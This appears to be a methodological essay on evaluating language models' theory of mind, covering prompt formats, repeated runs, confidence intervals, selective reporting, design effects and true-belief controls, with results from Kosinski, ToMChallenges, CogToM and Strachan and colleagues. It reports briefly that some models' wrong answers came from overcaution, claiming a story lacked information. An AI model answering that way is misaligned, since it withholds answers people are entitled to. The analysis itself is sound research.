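Many widely noticed claims are about closed chatbots, and nobody outside the company can repeat a test on one exactly. Psychologists can't repeat a test on a child exactly either. Frank (2023), in *Baby steps in evaluating the capacities of large language models*, recommended the methods of developmental psychology for studying what underlies a model's behaviour.

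In an online thread that April, Frank (2023) had argued that without fixed versions of chatbots and a way to repeat the random draws, testers have to treat chatbots as "non-human subjects". One generated answer then corresponds to one measurement of one person. One person's answer to a single question about graph colouring, a problem from computer science, wouldn't show what people in general can or can't compute. Frank asked for dozens of answers and dozens of questions as a bare minimum. He later added that testers should use new questions and vary the settings they have access to, such as temperature.

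Running the prompt dozens of times is reasonable, because a model that is right 74% of the time has about a 5% chance of giving ten correct answers in a row. To have the same chance of giving fifty in a row, it would have to be right about 94% of the time.

Ma, Gao and Xu (2023) point out in *ToMChallenges* that the comparison with human subjects is limited because psychologists test many children, while GPT-4 is only one subject. Running one question a hundred times gives a hundred measurements of that same subject. Ma and colleagues conclude that a claim about a human-like ability needs support from a variety of prompts and tasks.

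### The form of the question

Ma and colleagues wrote 30 stories on the Sally-Anne pattern and 30 on the Smarties pattern, changing only names, places and objects. Each story came with six questions about the facts, the characters' beliefs, and their beliefs about each other's beliefs. The researchers put each question in six formats, at temperature zero. These are the average scores of two of the three models they tested:

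| Format | GPT-3.5, Sally-Anne | GPT-3.5, Smarties | GPT-4, Sally-Anne | GPT-4, Smarties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 82% | 95% | 91% | 88% |
| Fill in the blank | 93% | 96% | 99% | 88% |
| True or false | 65% | 46% | 100% | 92% |
| True or false, with written reasoning | 57% | 34% | 99% | 92% |
| Open question | 68% | 37% | 84% | 90% |
| Text completion | 92% | 78% | 92% | 84% |

On the Smarties stories, GPT-3.5 would have looked excellent to a tester who used only fill-in-the-blank prompts and poor to one who asked open questions. GPT-4's scores varied much less across formats, and its worst format differed between the two tests. Both models are now old, so the scores are weak evidence about current chatbots, but they show how much the choice of prompt format can affect the result.

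The wrong answers explain part of the gap. When GPT-3.5 could reply freely about the Smarties stories, Ma and colleagues classed 114 of its errors as overly cautious, such as saying that the story did not give the information. A blank to fill in leaves less room for such caution. Another 38 errors contained invented or contradictory details. Ma and colleagues did not find the error young children make, which is to credit a character with knowledge the character lacks.

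Because Ma and colleagues printed their exact prompts, readers can also spot a problem with the questions. One begins "After Juanita opened the bag" and asks what Juanita would expect to find in it. The answer marked correct is a plate, as the label says, although by then she would have seen the vest inside. A model that took the question literally would be marked wrong despite reasoning well.

Researchers disagree about which format should count. Shapira and colleagues found that changing the format moved GPT-4's score on social questions by seven points. They accept that the most effective format may bring out an ability that other formats miss, but hold that a model with theory of mind should do well in all of them. That standard is demanding, since Frank notes that children also often pass or fail depending on how the tester frames the task. Ma and colleagues did not test human adults,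 so it is unclear how consistent people would be across the same six formats. The safest course is to choose the format before seeing any answers and to report results from the others as well.

Testing in a single format also doesn't reliably show which questions are hard for a model. In *Measured or Real?* (2026), researchers gave 15 models 2,365 science questions in 32 combinations of wording, option order and number of worked examples. They estimated how reliably one combination ranks the questions by difficulty for each model. On a scale where 1 is perfect, no estimate was above 0.65. So when a chatbot fails one story and passes another, the difference may come from how the stories were presented rather than from what the characters believe.

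### How steady recent models are

Newer models answer more consistently when a test is repeated, on at least some tasks. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) use two terms from psychological testing, test-retest reliability (agreement between repeats of the same test) and parallel-forms reliability (agreement between versions that should measure the same thing). They offered models a choice between a guaranteed payment and an even chance of 20 points or nothing, 50 times for each of eleven payments, and calculated the payment at which each model would switch from the gamble to the payment. The standard deviation of this switching point between runs was 0.03 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.31 for Claude Opus 5. Showing the eleven choices together instead of separately made no difference to GPT-5.6 Sol's switching point but moved Claude Opus 5's by about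 1.5 points.

Mikaelson and colleagues think that newer models give more consistent answers because they more often calculate the average payoff. False-belief stories have no such formula, so the finding may not apply to them.

The best models still sometimes get easy questions wrong. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are simple for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The test was not about theory of mind, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. The questions come in families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. When a model had to be right across repeated runs and all the variants in a family, the five averaged 85.8%. Kelly and colleagues built the families from questions that at least one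 of five models had got wrong in trials, so the drop may be smaller for ordinary easy questions. The drop is still a reason to repeat and reword a prompt, even when the first answer is right.

If the tester has recorded everything and the model passes on 98 of 100 runs, the answer can't fairly be called a fluke. But a repeatable result may not represent what the model does with other stories. Shapira and colleagues regenerated GPT models' answers to altered false-belief stories several times and kept getting similar results, even where the answers were wrong. In *ToMChallenges*, GPT-3.5's scores on open Sally-Anne questions had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points across stories, although all 30 stories came from the same template. Running one of those stories a hundred times would give a precise score for that story but leave the other 29 untested.

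## Choosing the stories and counting the answers

Critics of single-prompt tests also object that the story may not be typical, and that the tester may have picked it because the model did well on it. The strength of these objections depends mostly on how many stories the tester used and how the tester got them.

### What a run of passes establishes

Suppose a model would pass a certain share of all stories of some kind, and a tester draws *n* of those stories at random. A 95% confidence interval is a range for that share, calculated by a method whose ranges contain the true share at least 95% of the time. When the model passes all *n* stories, the exact method sets the lower limit at the share *p* for which *n* passes in a row would have a 2.5% chance. So *p*^*n* = 0.025, which gives *p* = 0.025^(1/*n*).

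| Stories passed | Exact 95% interval for the share the model would pass |
|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 2.5% to 100% |
| 10 of 10 | 69% to 100% |
| 40 of 40 | 91% to 100% |
| 37 of 40 | 80% to 98% |

A model that passes one story might still fail 97 in every 100. The last row shows GPT-3.5's first score on Kosinski's tasks. The revised score was one task lower, which was enough to change his comparison from nine-year-olds to seven-year-olds.

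The error bar that testers usually report is misleading for perfect scores. Its formula is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is now the observed score, so ten passes in ten give an error bar of zero, as if the model were certain to pass every time. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated many small tests and found that intervals based on this formula were usually far too narrow. They consider the exact method too cautious and prefer Wilson's interval or a simple Bayesian one. For ten passes in ten, the lower limit is 72% with Wilson's method and 69% with the exact method. For one pass in one, the limits are 21% and 2.5%, so even Wilson's method allows for a model that usually fails.

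All these intervals assume that the tester drew the stories independently and at random. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as random draws from a much larger, imaginary collection, and the score as an estimate of how the model would do on the whole collection. If the stories are hand-picked, nobody can say what that collection is. A tester who fills in a template with random names and objects, as Ma and colleagues did for *ToMChallenges*, knows exactly what the collection is, but every story has the same plot. Stories written by several people vary more, but it is less clear what collection they represent.

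A test of a single chatbot needs many stories, because only the stories can provide variety. Psychologists often give each child only one or two stories, but they test many children, and many laboratories have repeated the work with different materials.

### Selection

Selective reporting can mislead more than a small sample does. If a model passes 30% of the time and someone tries five stories, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. A user who posts only that pass describes one conversation accurately but gives a misleading impression of the model. Selective reporting can mislead even if nobody tries more than once. If a thousand people each try one story on a model that passes 1% of the time, about ten will have a success to post.

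The same arithmetic applies when sceptics look for failures. A model that passes 95% of the time has a 64% chance of failing at least one of twenty stories, and a failure may be the only one of the twenty answers that anyone shares.

Choosing prompts by their earlier results is a less obvious form of selection. In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander took six prompts that GPT-3 had failed in Marcus and Davis's 2020 tests and tried them on a newer version. It got four right and one wrong, and one answer was questionable. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, objected that retesting only the failures could reveal improvement but not deterioration. When they reran all 80 examples, the success rate had risen only from 45% to 50%. The newer version failed one prompt that GPT-3 had answered correctly in 2020, saying that five frogs, rather than seven, are on a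 log after two of six leave and three join.

A model that had not changed could also have seemed to improve in Alexander's test. If its answers varied at random and it got each prompt right half the time, it would pass an average of three out of any six prompts it had failed before. The full rerun avoids this problem, but with only 80 examples its margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way, so a gain of five points could easily be chance.

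### Why more runs do not replace more stories

Marcus and Davis ran 157 tests in 2020 but used only about 80 distinct examples, almost all of them at two settings. Two answers to the same prompt tend to agree, so their 157 answers contain less information than answers to 157 different prompts would.

Survey statisticians measure this loss with a number called the design effect. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, give the formula in a discussion of how to test language models:

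design effect = 1 + ρ(*m* − 1)

Here *m* is the number of runs per story, and ρ is the within-story correlation. ρ is 0 if the result of one run doesn't help predict the next run of the same story, and 1 if all runs of a story always agree. If a tester runs 30 stories ten times each and ρ is 0.8, the design effect is 1 + 0.8 × 9 = 8.2, so the 300 answers carry as much information as 300/8.2, or about 37, independent answers. Running each story a thousand times would barely help, because the equivalent number of independent answers can never exceed 30/0.8 = 37.5. Running 300 different stories once each would give the equivalent of 300 independent answers.

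A correlation of 0.8 is realistic, at least for other kinds of test. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports measured correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 on a set of programming problems. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), language models judged each of many answers ten times. The correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgements were worth between one and two independent ones. Didenko and colleagues also cite an analysis in which going from one run to twenty raised a measure of reliability only from 0.347 to 0.365.

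Miller explains why repeating the same questions helps only up to a point. A score varies partly because the model's answer to a given question varies, and partly because some questions are harder than others. Repeated runs average out the first kind of variation but do not reduce the second.

Setting the temperature to zero does not solve the problem and can make it worse. Miller imagines a true-or-false test in which, at temperature 1, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. The variance between questions, which repeating them cannot reduce, is then 1/12. At temperature zero, the model either always passes or always fails each question, and that variance triples to 1/4.

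The correction also applies when one story comes with several questions, as false-belief stories usually do. In a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the correct error bar was about three times as wide as the naive one. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023), an expanded version of Kosinski's study, used 640 prompts, grouped into 40 tasks of 16. A model had to get all 16 right to solve a task, so the sample size is 40. Two of the older models each solved eight tasks (20%), for which the exact interval runs from 9% to 36%.

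A tester who can do 300 runs and wants to know how a chatbot handles stories in general should use most of the runs on new stories and the rest on repeats to check reliability.

### What six stories can refute

GPT-3.5 got five of Davis's six "awkward question" stories wrong, which would be very unlikely if its error rate were 20%, the figure Davis attributed to Kosinski. The exact confidence interval for its error rate on such stories runs from 36% to more than 99%. Six stories are therefore enough to rule out 20%, but not to tell whether the model gets a bit more than a third of such stories wrong or nearly all of them.

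Davis's calculation assumes that the error rate is 0.2 and that Davis's six stories are independent draws from the kind of stories to which that rate applies. A very low probability shows that at least one of these assumptions is probably false, but not which one. Davis blamed the second. One person wrote all six stories with the same aim, so they may well share a feature that misled the model. If they were so alike that the model always got either all of them right or all of them wrong, then with an error rate of 0.2 it would get all six wrong one time in five.

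Davis mentions that in the one story GPT-3.5 got right, the character Sam doesn't ask a question. The model may have been calling almost any question awkward once the prompt had raised the possibility. More stories in which people ask harmless questions would test this. Davis also allows that people might disagree about which questions are awkward, so it would help to have several people judge the stories before the model is tested.

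A small sample can refute a claim of near-perfect performance much more easily than it can support one. A model that passed 95% of stories would fail three or more out of five only about 0.1% of the time. But the lower limit of the exact interval reaches 95% only if a model passes 72 random stories without a failure, and 99% only if it passes 368. Small samples are also poor evidence that a model lacks an ability entirely. Even after five failures in five, the interval extends up to 52%, so the model might pass half of all such stories.

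### From one kind of story to several

A perfect score on 368 Sally-Anne stories would not show how a model handles sarcasm, hidden feelings or a guest's tactless remark. The early studies that tested more than one kind of task found that scores differed widely between tasks.

In *Neural Theory-of-Mind?*, Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-3 on SocialIQa, a set of questions about social situations, and ToMi, a set of computer-generated Sally-Anne stories. Shapira and colleagues later used both. GPT-3 got 55% of the SocialIQa questions right, more than 30 percentage points below people. It often mixed up the characters. When Aubrey earned money by babysitting Tracey's children, GPT-3 answered that Tracey would want to save up for a vacation, which is what Aubrey might do. On ToMi, it got at most 60% of the questions about characters' beliefs right, where guessing would score 50%,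 but 90% to 100% of the questions about where things really were.

Sap and colleagues accepted that GPT-3 might have used surface patterns in the questions. They argued that such patterns would have made the tests easier, so GPT-3's real abilities might be even weaker than its scores indicated. They said that success on the two tests was necessary but not sufficient for theory of mind.

Shapira and colleagues extended the comparison to 15 models and six tasks in 2023, and found that no model did well on all six. One model scored 96% on questions about the 1944 film of moving triangles and a circle. GPT-4 scored 27% on a set of faux pas stories, worse than a program that always gives the most common answer. The best scores tended to be on the oldest tests, possibly because researchers had been writing harder tests as models improved, or because models had had more chance to train on the old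 ones.

An average can hide similar differences within a single task. GPT-3.5 scored 70% on the ToMi questions overall, but only 46% on those about false beliefs. Shapira and colleagues recommend judging a test's difficulty by the lowest score on any of its parts. They also hold that a model that fails even one theory-of-mind task does not have theory of mind in general. Whether that standard is fair depends on how people do on the same tasks and whether a low score has another cause. For example, Strachan and colleagues found that many of GPT-4's faux pas errors came from caution.

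### Six experiments with people for comparison

Jones, Trott and Bergen (2024), in *Comparing Humans and Large Language Models on an Experimental Protocol Inventory*, gave the same written materials to people and to GPT-3. Their set of six experiments, EPITOME, draws on published psychology studies. The researchers registered their plans for four of the six in advance to reduce the risk of choosing materials or analyses that would bias the results. The GPT-3 version in the table dates from 2022.

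| Experiment | What it tests | GPT-3 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Where a character thinks a moved object is | 74% | 83% |
| Recursive mindreading | Beliefs about beliefs, up to seven levels deep | 73% | 84% |
| Short story | What the characters in a Hemingway story feel, and why | 62% | 46% |
| Strange stories | Why a character says something that isn't literally true | 83% | 86% |
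| Indirect request | Whether a remark such as "it's cold in here" is a request | 50% | 63% |
| Scalar implicature, with "some" | What "some of the pizzas" implies if the speaker has checked only a few | 25% | 59% |
| Scalar implicature, with numbers | The same, when the speaker gives a number | 45% | 73% |

A tester who used only the short story would have concluded that GPT-3 was better than people at understanding feelings, while one who used only the scalar implicature experiment would have concluded that it was worse than people at grasping what speakers know. People's scores also varied widely and were below 50% on the short story. If failing one task meant lacking theory of mind, many of the people tested would lack it.

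The indirect-request result shows why the number of stories matters here too. In one example, a heater is broken, and the speaker either knows this or doesn't. A speaker who knows is less likely to be asking for the heat to be turned on. GPT-3 interpreted every remark as a request, whatever the speaker knew, and so scored exactly 50%. Yet the statistical test found no significant difference between its accuracy and people's. Jones and colleagues warn that some of their experiments had too few stories to detect real effects, and this one had only 16 pairs. GPT-3's pattern of answers is more informative here than the comparison of scores.

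The human scores also have a weakness. In the false-belief experiment, Jones and colleagues used existing data from 1,156 people and excluded 513 of them for getting at least one question about the object's real location wrong. They acknowledge that such exclusions may have made people look better than they are.

Another reason to use many tasks, according to Jones and colleagues, is that people who do well on one theory-of-mind task do not necessarily do well on another. A single task therefore provides only limited evidence about theory of mind, even in people.

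### Forty-six tasks

The widest comparison so far is *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, January 2026), which published 8,513 multiple-choice questions covering 46 types of task and tested 22 models on them in Chinese and English. It put each question to each model five times with the options in different orders, because models can favour an option for its position.

The old scores no longer describe good models. Models from 2023 such as Llama 2 averaged 45% to 55%, while GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, both from late 2025, averaged more than 80%. On tasks that earlier test sets covered, average scores for most questions were close to the maximum. A chatbot given one of the classic stories will now probably pass, so the tester will learn little from the result.

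Tasks new to such test sets were often harder. GPT-5.1 scored 96% on stories in which a character hides an emotion, but 62% on the See-Know Task, which tests whether someone understands that people know what they have seen and may not know what they haven't. Children usually master the See-Know Task years before the hidden-emotion stories. Tong and colleagues suggest that models may learn to imitate theory of mind from patterns in text instead of developing it from perception, as children do. The scores fit that explanation but can't establish it.

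The lowest scores were on tasks about what another person can see from where they are. The median was around 20%, although guessing among four options would score 25%. Scores below chance suggest that the models made a consistent error, such as describing the scene from the wrong viewpoint. But there are reasons not to conclude that they lack the ability:

- Only two of the 46 tasks are of this kind. For one of them, the researchers made 300 questions by changing the nouns in five examples, so the questions are far from independent.
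- That task also skipped the stage at which two people independently checked the answers.
- The prompt told models to give only a letter, with no explanation or reasoning. Working out a view from across the room is hard to do in one step, and many current models would normally reason in writing first.

The high scores also need careful interpretation. GPT-5.1 wrote the first drafts of most of the questions and their answers. When human annotators disagreed with its answer, the researchers revised the question or threw it out, which may have favoured GPT-5.1. On the hidden-emotion questions, two annotators working independently agreed only 86% of the time, less than GPT-5.1's later score of 96%. On stories about beliefs about beliefs, they agreed 72% of the time, so a model's low score there may partly reflect unclear stories.

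### Whether a list can be complete

Tong and colleagues organised their tasks using a list of 36 abilities in seven groups: emotions, desires, intentions, perception, knowledge, beliefs and non-literal language. By their count, CogToM covers all 36, and ToMi covers three.

Covering every ability on a list is useful only if the list is complete. Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser (2025) explain in *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* that the seven groups come from a review of studies of children up to five. Adults need theory of mind for much that five-year-olds rarely do, such as negotiating a contract. Even the list for children varies between researchers. Sarıtaş and colleagues include working out what someone else can hear, which is not among CogToM's 36 abilities. Deciding what a test covers also takes judgement. Tong and colleagues give EPITOME no credit for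 beliefs about beliefs, although one of its experiments includes beliefs nested seven levels deep.

Shapira and colleagues argue that theory of mind is "unbounded in scope" because most human interaction requires it. If they are right, any set of tasks is only a sample, and the earlier questions about stories also apply to tasks: how many there are, who chose them, and whether several are really the same task. Nobody has drawn tasks at random from everything that people do with theory of mind, and it is hard to see how anyone could.

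Long lists of tasks are still useful because they can show where a general claim fails, but only if testers report each task's score separately. A model that scored 90% on 44 of the CogToM tasks and 20% on the other two would average 87%, and a reader who saw only the average would miss the two low scores.

A tester can also make the narrower claim that a model can handle false-belief stories, and passing 72 randomly drawn ones is good evidence for it. GPT-5.1's score on the See-Know Task is a reason to test even a closely related ability before extending the claim to it.

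## Control stories that a shortcut would get wrong

A tester can draw hundreds of false-belief stories at random and still learn little, because a chatbot may answer all of them correctly with a single shortcut. A correct answer is evidence against a shortcut only if that shortcut would probably have produced a wrong answer.

As calculated earlier, if a model that tracks beliefs passes 95% of standard stories and one that follows a familiar pattern passes 90%, a pass multiplies the odds of belief-tracking by only 1.06. In a control version of the story, the character watches the object being moved and so knows where it is. If the belief-tracking model gets this version right 90% of the time, while the pattern-following model usually answers as if the character had missed the move and is right only 10% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1, or 9, and a fail divides them by 9.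 Starting from a 20% chance of belief-tracking, a pass on the standard story raises the probability to 21%, while a pass on the control raises it to 69%.

The changed story is a true-belief control. Psychologists also use such controls with people. *Assessing the integrity of the cognitive processes involved in belief reasoning* describes a video test for patients with brain damage, in which a woman points at one of two boxes. A patient who always chose the box the woman didn't point at would get the false-belief trials right but the true-belief trials wrong.

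*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) reports a clear example of a shortcut in a small language model. The model scored 94% on stories about beliefs that mentioned only one colour, where it could answer by copying that colour. It scored 28% when the story mentioned two colours, although picking one of them at random would have scored 50%. The paper attributes the low score to a pull towards naming the real colour.

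### Which shortcut each control catches

A tester needs false-belief stories as well as true-belief ones. *SimpleToM* (2024) explains that when a character's belief matches the facts, a right answer may simply report the facts.

In the final version of his study, Kosinski gave each of his 40 tasks eight stories: a false-belief story, three true-belief controls, and a reversed version of each of the four. The table applies three simple rules to the story in which John puts the cat in the basket and Mark moves it to the box.

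| Rule for predicting where John will look | John is away during the move | John watches the move | Mark phones John about the move | Mark puts the cat back in the basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the place where the cat is | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |
| Name the place where John put it | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Assume that John is mistaken | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

Each of the three rules gives the wrong answer on at least one story, but no single story makes all three answer wrongly. The reversed versions, in which the cat starts in the box, identify a model that merely prefers the word "basket".

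The controls for the popcorn story are similar. In one, Sam looks inside the bag before reading the label. In another, the label is correct. In the third, a cousin tells her by phone what is in the bag, and she believes it. A model that always quotes the label passes only the control with the correct label. GPT-4 passed all three, though less reliably when Sam had looked inside. In 1,000 runs of that story at temperature 1, 88.5% of its completions had Sam telling a friend about popcorn and 11.5% about chocolate.

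Naming the last place where John saw the cat or was told it was does get every version of the cat story right. But for stories about where things are, that rule is so close to tracking John's beliefs that it is hard to call it a shortcut.

Kosinski argues that a superficial language pattern is unlikely to produce the right answers across all eight stories. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) accept that he included controls against simple rules. But they want testers to examine other explanations, such as explicit training on theory-of-mind tasks. They suggest using tasks with radically different patterns, because changing only the names and objects leaves the old pattern in place.

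### Kosinski's scores from version to version

The first versions of Kosinski's paper had no true-belief controls. In March 2023 he reported that GPT-3.5 (davinci-003) solved 90% of the tasks. In the August version, which added the controls, it solved 35%. He revised the tasks again in November, and in the paper PNAS published in 2024, the same model solved 20% and GPT-4 solved 75%.

According to the change log, the drops in August and November resulted from revisions that reviewers had recommended, and both times "the results and the conclusions remain the same". The second claim is hard to accept for GPT-3.5, which fell from the level of seven-year-olds to below that of three-year-olds. The broader conclusion survived because by then GPT-4 had replaced it as the best model, with a score that Kosinski compared to that of six-year-olds.

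The controls account for only part of the fall. GPT-3.5 solved 60% of the tasks on the final wording of the false-belief stories without the controls. Revising the stories therefore lowered its score by 30 percentage points, and adding the controls lowered it by another 40. The first version of the cat story said that John didn't know what had happened while he was away, but the final version leaves the reader to work that out. Kosinski also replaced the unfinished sentence about what Sam believes with one in which she phones a friend to say what she has found.

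GPT-4's score fell less, from 95% to 75%. The first score is for the March 2023 model and the second for the June model, so both the model and the test had changed. In the final version, GPT-4 solved 90% of the popcorn-type tasks but only 60% of the cat-type ones.

### What a joint score hides

Each task had eight stories, and each story had two prompts, one about the facts and one about the character's belief. A model solved a task only if it got all 16 prompts right. If a model gets a share *q* of the prompts right and its errors are independent, it solves a share *q*^16 of the tasks.

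| Tasks solved | Prompts right, if errors are independent |
|---|---|
| 20% (GPT-3.5) | 0.20^(1/16) ≈ 90% |
| 75% (GPT-4) | 0.75^(1/16) ≈ 98% |

A gap of 55 points in tasks solved may therefore reflect a gap of only about eight points per prompt. A model that chose between the two words at random would solve one task in 65,536.

The same arithmetic makes GPT-3.5's fall from 60% to 20% harder to interpret. Without the controls, each task had only four prompts, so a model that solved 60% of tasks would have got about 88% of prompts right. At that rate, it would solve 0.6^4, or about 13%, of tasks with 16 prompts. GPT-3.5 solved 20%, so its score could have fallen that far just because each task had four times as many prompts, even if the controls were no harder than the false-belief stories. A model that always assumed the character was mistaken would have solved no tasks once the controls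 were included.

However, the errors may not have been independent. If they were concentrated in certain tasks, adding more questions of the same difficulty would have lowered GPT-3.5's score less, so the controls must have been harder for it. Separate scores for each kind of story would help show whether the controls were harder.

Another test, which uses faux pas stories, has been scored both by question and by whole story. Holl-Etten, Schnaderbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models*, cite a study in which GPT-4 answered 74% of the questions correctly on a set of these stories with four questions each. If its errors were independent, it would get all four right on 30% of the stories (0.74^4). Shapira and colleagues reported a similar figure for GPT-4 on such stories, 27%, when a story counted as correct only if every answer was right. A reader given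 both scores can see how rarely GPT-4 got a whole story right, and is less likely to conclude that it hardly understood the stories.

### Whether the rule is too strict

Kosinski acknowledges that his scoring is stricter than is usual for people. This makes the comparison with six-year-olds unfair to GPT-4, because the children, whose scores come from the analysis of 178 studies described earlier, did not have to get 16 prompts right to pass.

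Children would probably do badly under Kosinski's rule. They begin to fail true-belief controls around age four, when they begin to pass false-belief tasks, and pass the controls again only at about eight to ten, according to studies reviewed in *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?* (Schidelko and Rakoczy, 2025). A five-year-old may hear that Maxi watched his mother move the chocolate and still say he will look in the old place.

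Psychologists disagree about the reason. William Fabricius thinks these children use the shortcut suggested by his three-box experiment, and assume that someone who can't see where a thing is will look in the wrong place. In most of these control stories, the character watches the move, leaves, and comes back before the question, which is enough to trigger the shortcut. Schidelko and Rakoczy think the children understand beliefs but find the question confusing. Everyone present saw the move, so the answer is obvious, and a child may suspect a trick question.

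To test these explanations, Schidelko and Rakoczy studied 165 children aged four to seven. In one condition, a second character held a false belief, which gave the experimenter a reason to ask about the first character's true belief. The first character still left and came back, so the shortcut should have produced a wrong answer, but the children did well.

Fabricius replied in 2026 that only the oldest children had performed as the rival account predicted. In that condition, seven-and-a-half-year-olds scored 90%, while four-and-a-half-year-olds scored 55%, no better than chance. That October, Rakoczy and Schidelko answered in *More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development* (2026) that he had included children who failed a separate false-belief test. Among those who passed it, every age group got at least 75% right. Rakoczy and Schidelko acknowledge that their analysis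 of this condition was exploratory and that children may understand beliefs and still sometimes use the shortcut.

A failed control therefore also has more than one possible explanation. A chatbot may also treat an obvious question as a trick. Shapira and colleagues suggest this could happen because people seldom write down the obvious, so models trained on their writing may favour surprising continuations. Some of the errors in Kosinski's study were also debatable. Kosinski marked a model wrong when it said that a detective believed a container held "valuable evidence" instead of naming bullets or pills. He thinks follow-up questions would have raised the scores somewhat.

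Adults also rely on simpler reasoning when a question gets hard. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) tested people and models on beliefs about beliefs, up to five levels deep. Reasoning through fewer levels gives the wrong answer to some questions but can give the right answer to others. At the fourth level, people got only 6.7% of the first kind right, compared with 41.7% of the second. They could not reread the stories, which made the task harder for them. GPT-6 Sol showed a smaller gap in the same direction. The other three leading models did poorly on both kinds, so their scores give little evidence of whether they used the simpler reasoning.

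Kosinski's rule is reasonable for testing whether a model reliably tracks beliefs in simple stories, because such a model should also answer correctly when a character has watched the move. But the rule is a poor basis for comparing a model with children who took an easier test.

### A test set with and without negative cases

Shapira and colleagues used another test of whether models rely on the usual story pattern. They compared Kosinski's original Sally-Anne stories, in which the character is always mistaken, with 30 stories from ToMi, the computer-generated set. ToMi includes negative cases, which leave out or repeat information so that the usual answer no longer fits. The questions in both sets were unfinished sentences.

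| Model | Kosinski's original stories | ToMi, without beliefs about beliefs | ToMi, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (davinci-003) | 87% | 21% | 10% |
| GPT-3.5 (ChatGPT) | 65% | 48% | 27% |
| GPT-4 | 87% | 52% | 20% |

Kosinski's stories include no questions about beliefs about beliefs, so the middle column is the fairer comparison. Davinci-003 and GPT-4 got the same score on Kosinski's stories but were 31 points apart on the ToMi stories. A tester using only false-belief stories would have missed this difference.

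Shapira and colleagues conclude that the models may have recognised the Sally-Anne pattern in Kosinski's stories and based their answers on it. But the negative cases may explain only part of the gap, because ToMi's stories also differ from Kosinski's in other ways. They are stilted ("The boots is in the bathtub") and move several characters between rooms.

Shapira and colleagues also made a closer comparison by rewriting Kosinski's popcorn-type stories with correct labels. Nearly all the newer models did well on these controls, including davinci-003, which is evidence against the idea that it always predicted a false belief. But the true contents usually came last in these stories, so a model could have passed by repeating the last item mentioned. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* guarded against this by putting the clauses in random order and reporting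 accuracy separately for each order.

### Five tests and an answer that was always "no"

Strachan and colleagues showed that a test without controls can mislead even when testers repeat it and compare the results with people's. In 2023 they gave five tests to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, with 15 separate sessions per test for each model. They also recruited 1,907 people. About 50 took each of the five tests (250 in total), 900 took part in a follow-up on faux pas, and 757 answered altered false-belief stories, which people often got wrong too. Four of the tests had already been published, so the researchers wrote new stories for them to guard against memorised answers.

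The table compares each model's scores with people's on the published stories, or on the adapted ones in the case of irony.

| Test | What the respondent has to do | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Predict where a character will look | Equal | Equal | Equal |
| Irony | Say whether a character means a remark | Better | Worse | Worse |
| Hinting | Say what a speaker is hinting at | Better | No clear difference | Worse |
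| Strange stories | Explain why someone says something untrue | Better | No clear difference | Worse |
| Faux pas | Say whether the speaker knew the awkward fact | Worse | Worse | Better |

The false-belief test included true-belief controls, in which the second character moves a different object. People and models alike made almost no errors.

The irony test also included remarks that the speaker meant literally. GPT-3.5 recognised all of these but missed some of the ironic ones, so it leaned towards interpreting remarks literally. LLaMA2-70B made errors on both kinds, which suggests it had trouble telling them apart.

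LLaMA2-70B, the weakest model on most of the other tests, got every faux pas story right in all but one session, while GPT-3.5 got almost every story wrong. But every story contained a faux pas, so the right answer to the key question was always that the speaker didn't know. A model could therefore get full marks by always answering "no", regardless of the story.

Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations for the GPT models' errors. The models might be unable to infer what the speaker knew, they might produce the right answer but be unable to select it over the alternatives, or they might rank it as the likeliest answer but still not commit to it. When the models were given the question described earlier, about which was more likely, GPT-4's score rose to perfect, and GPT-3.5 improved but still missed the faux pas in about 9% of cases. These results fitted the third explanation,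 but a habit of assuming ignorance would also have produced them, because the right answer was again the same for every story.

The researchers then wrote six new stories with three endings each. In one story, Michael, who was an awkward boy and wrote poetry at school, meets Amanda from his English class at a reunion ten years later. In the faux pas ending, she tells him about an awkward boy who wrote poetry and says she hopes that boy isn't there. In the neutral ending, she asks where the bar is. In the third, she asks Michael whether he still writes poetry, which implies that she knows who he is. Each person answered a question about one story with one ending, and each model answered the question for every version 15 times, in separate sessions.

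People said "didn't know" more often after the faux pas than after the neutral ending, and "knew" more often after the third ending. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 followed the same pattern. LLaMA2-70B also said "didn't know" more often after the faux pas, but its answers to the third ending did not differ clearly from its answers to the neutral one. By itself, this lack of a clear difference is weak evidence of a bias, because the statistical analysis favoured "no difference" over "a difference" by less than two to one.

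The bias is easier to see in the answers to another question, whether anyone had said something they should not have. The table gives the share of "yes" answers.

| Respondent | Faux pas | Neutral | Knowledge implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 19% | 30% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 15% | 28% |
| GPT-3.5 | 100% | 71% | 88% |
| LLaMA2-70B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

LLaMA2-70B identified a faux pas even in the question about the bar. Its apparent success on the original test therefore came largely, if not entirely, from a tendency to identify a faux pas in every story and answer that the speaker didn't know.

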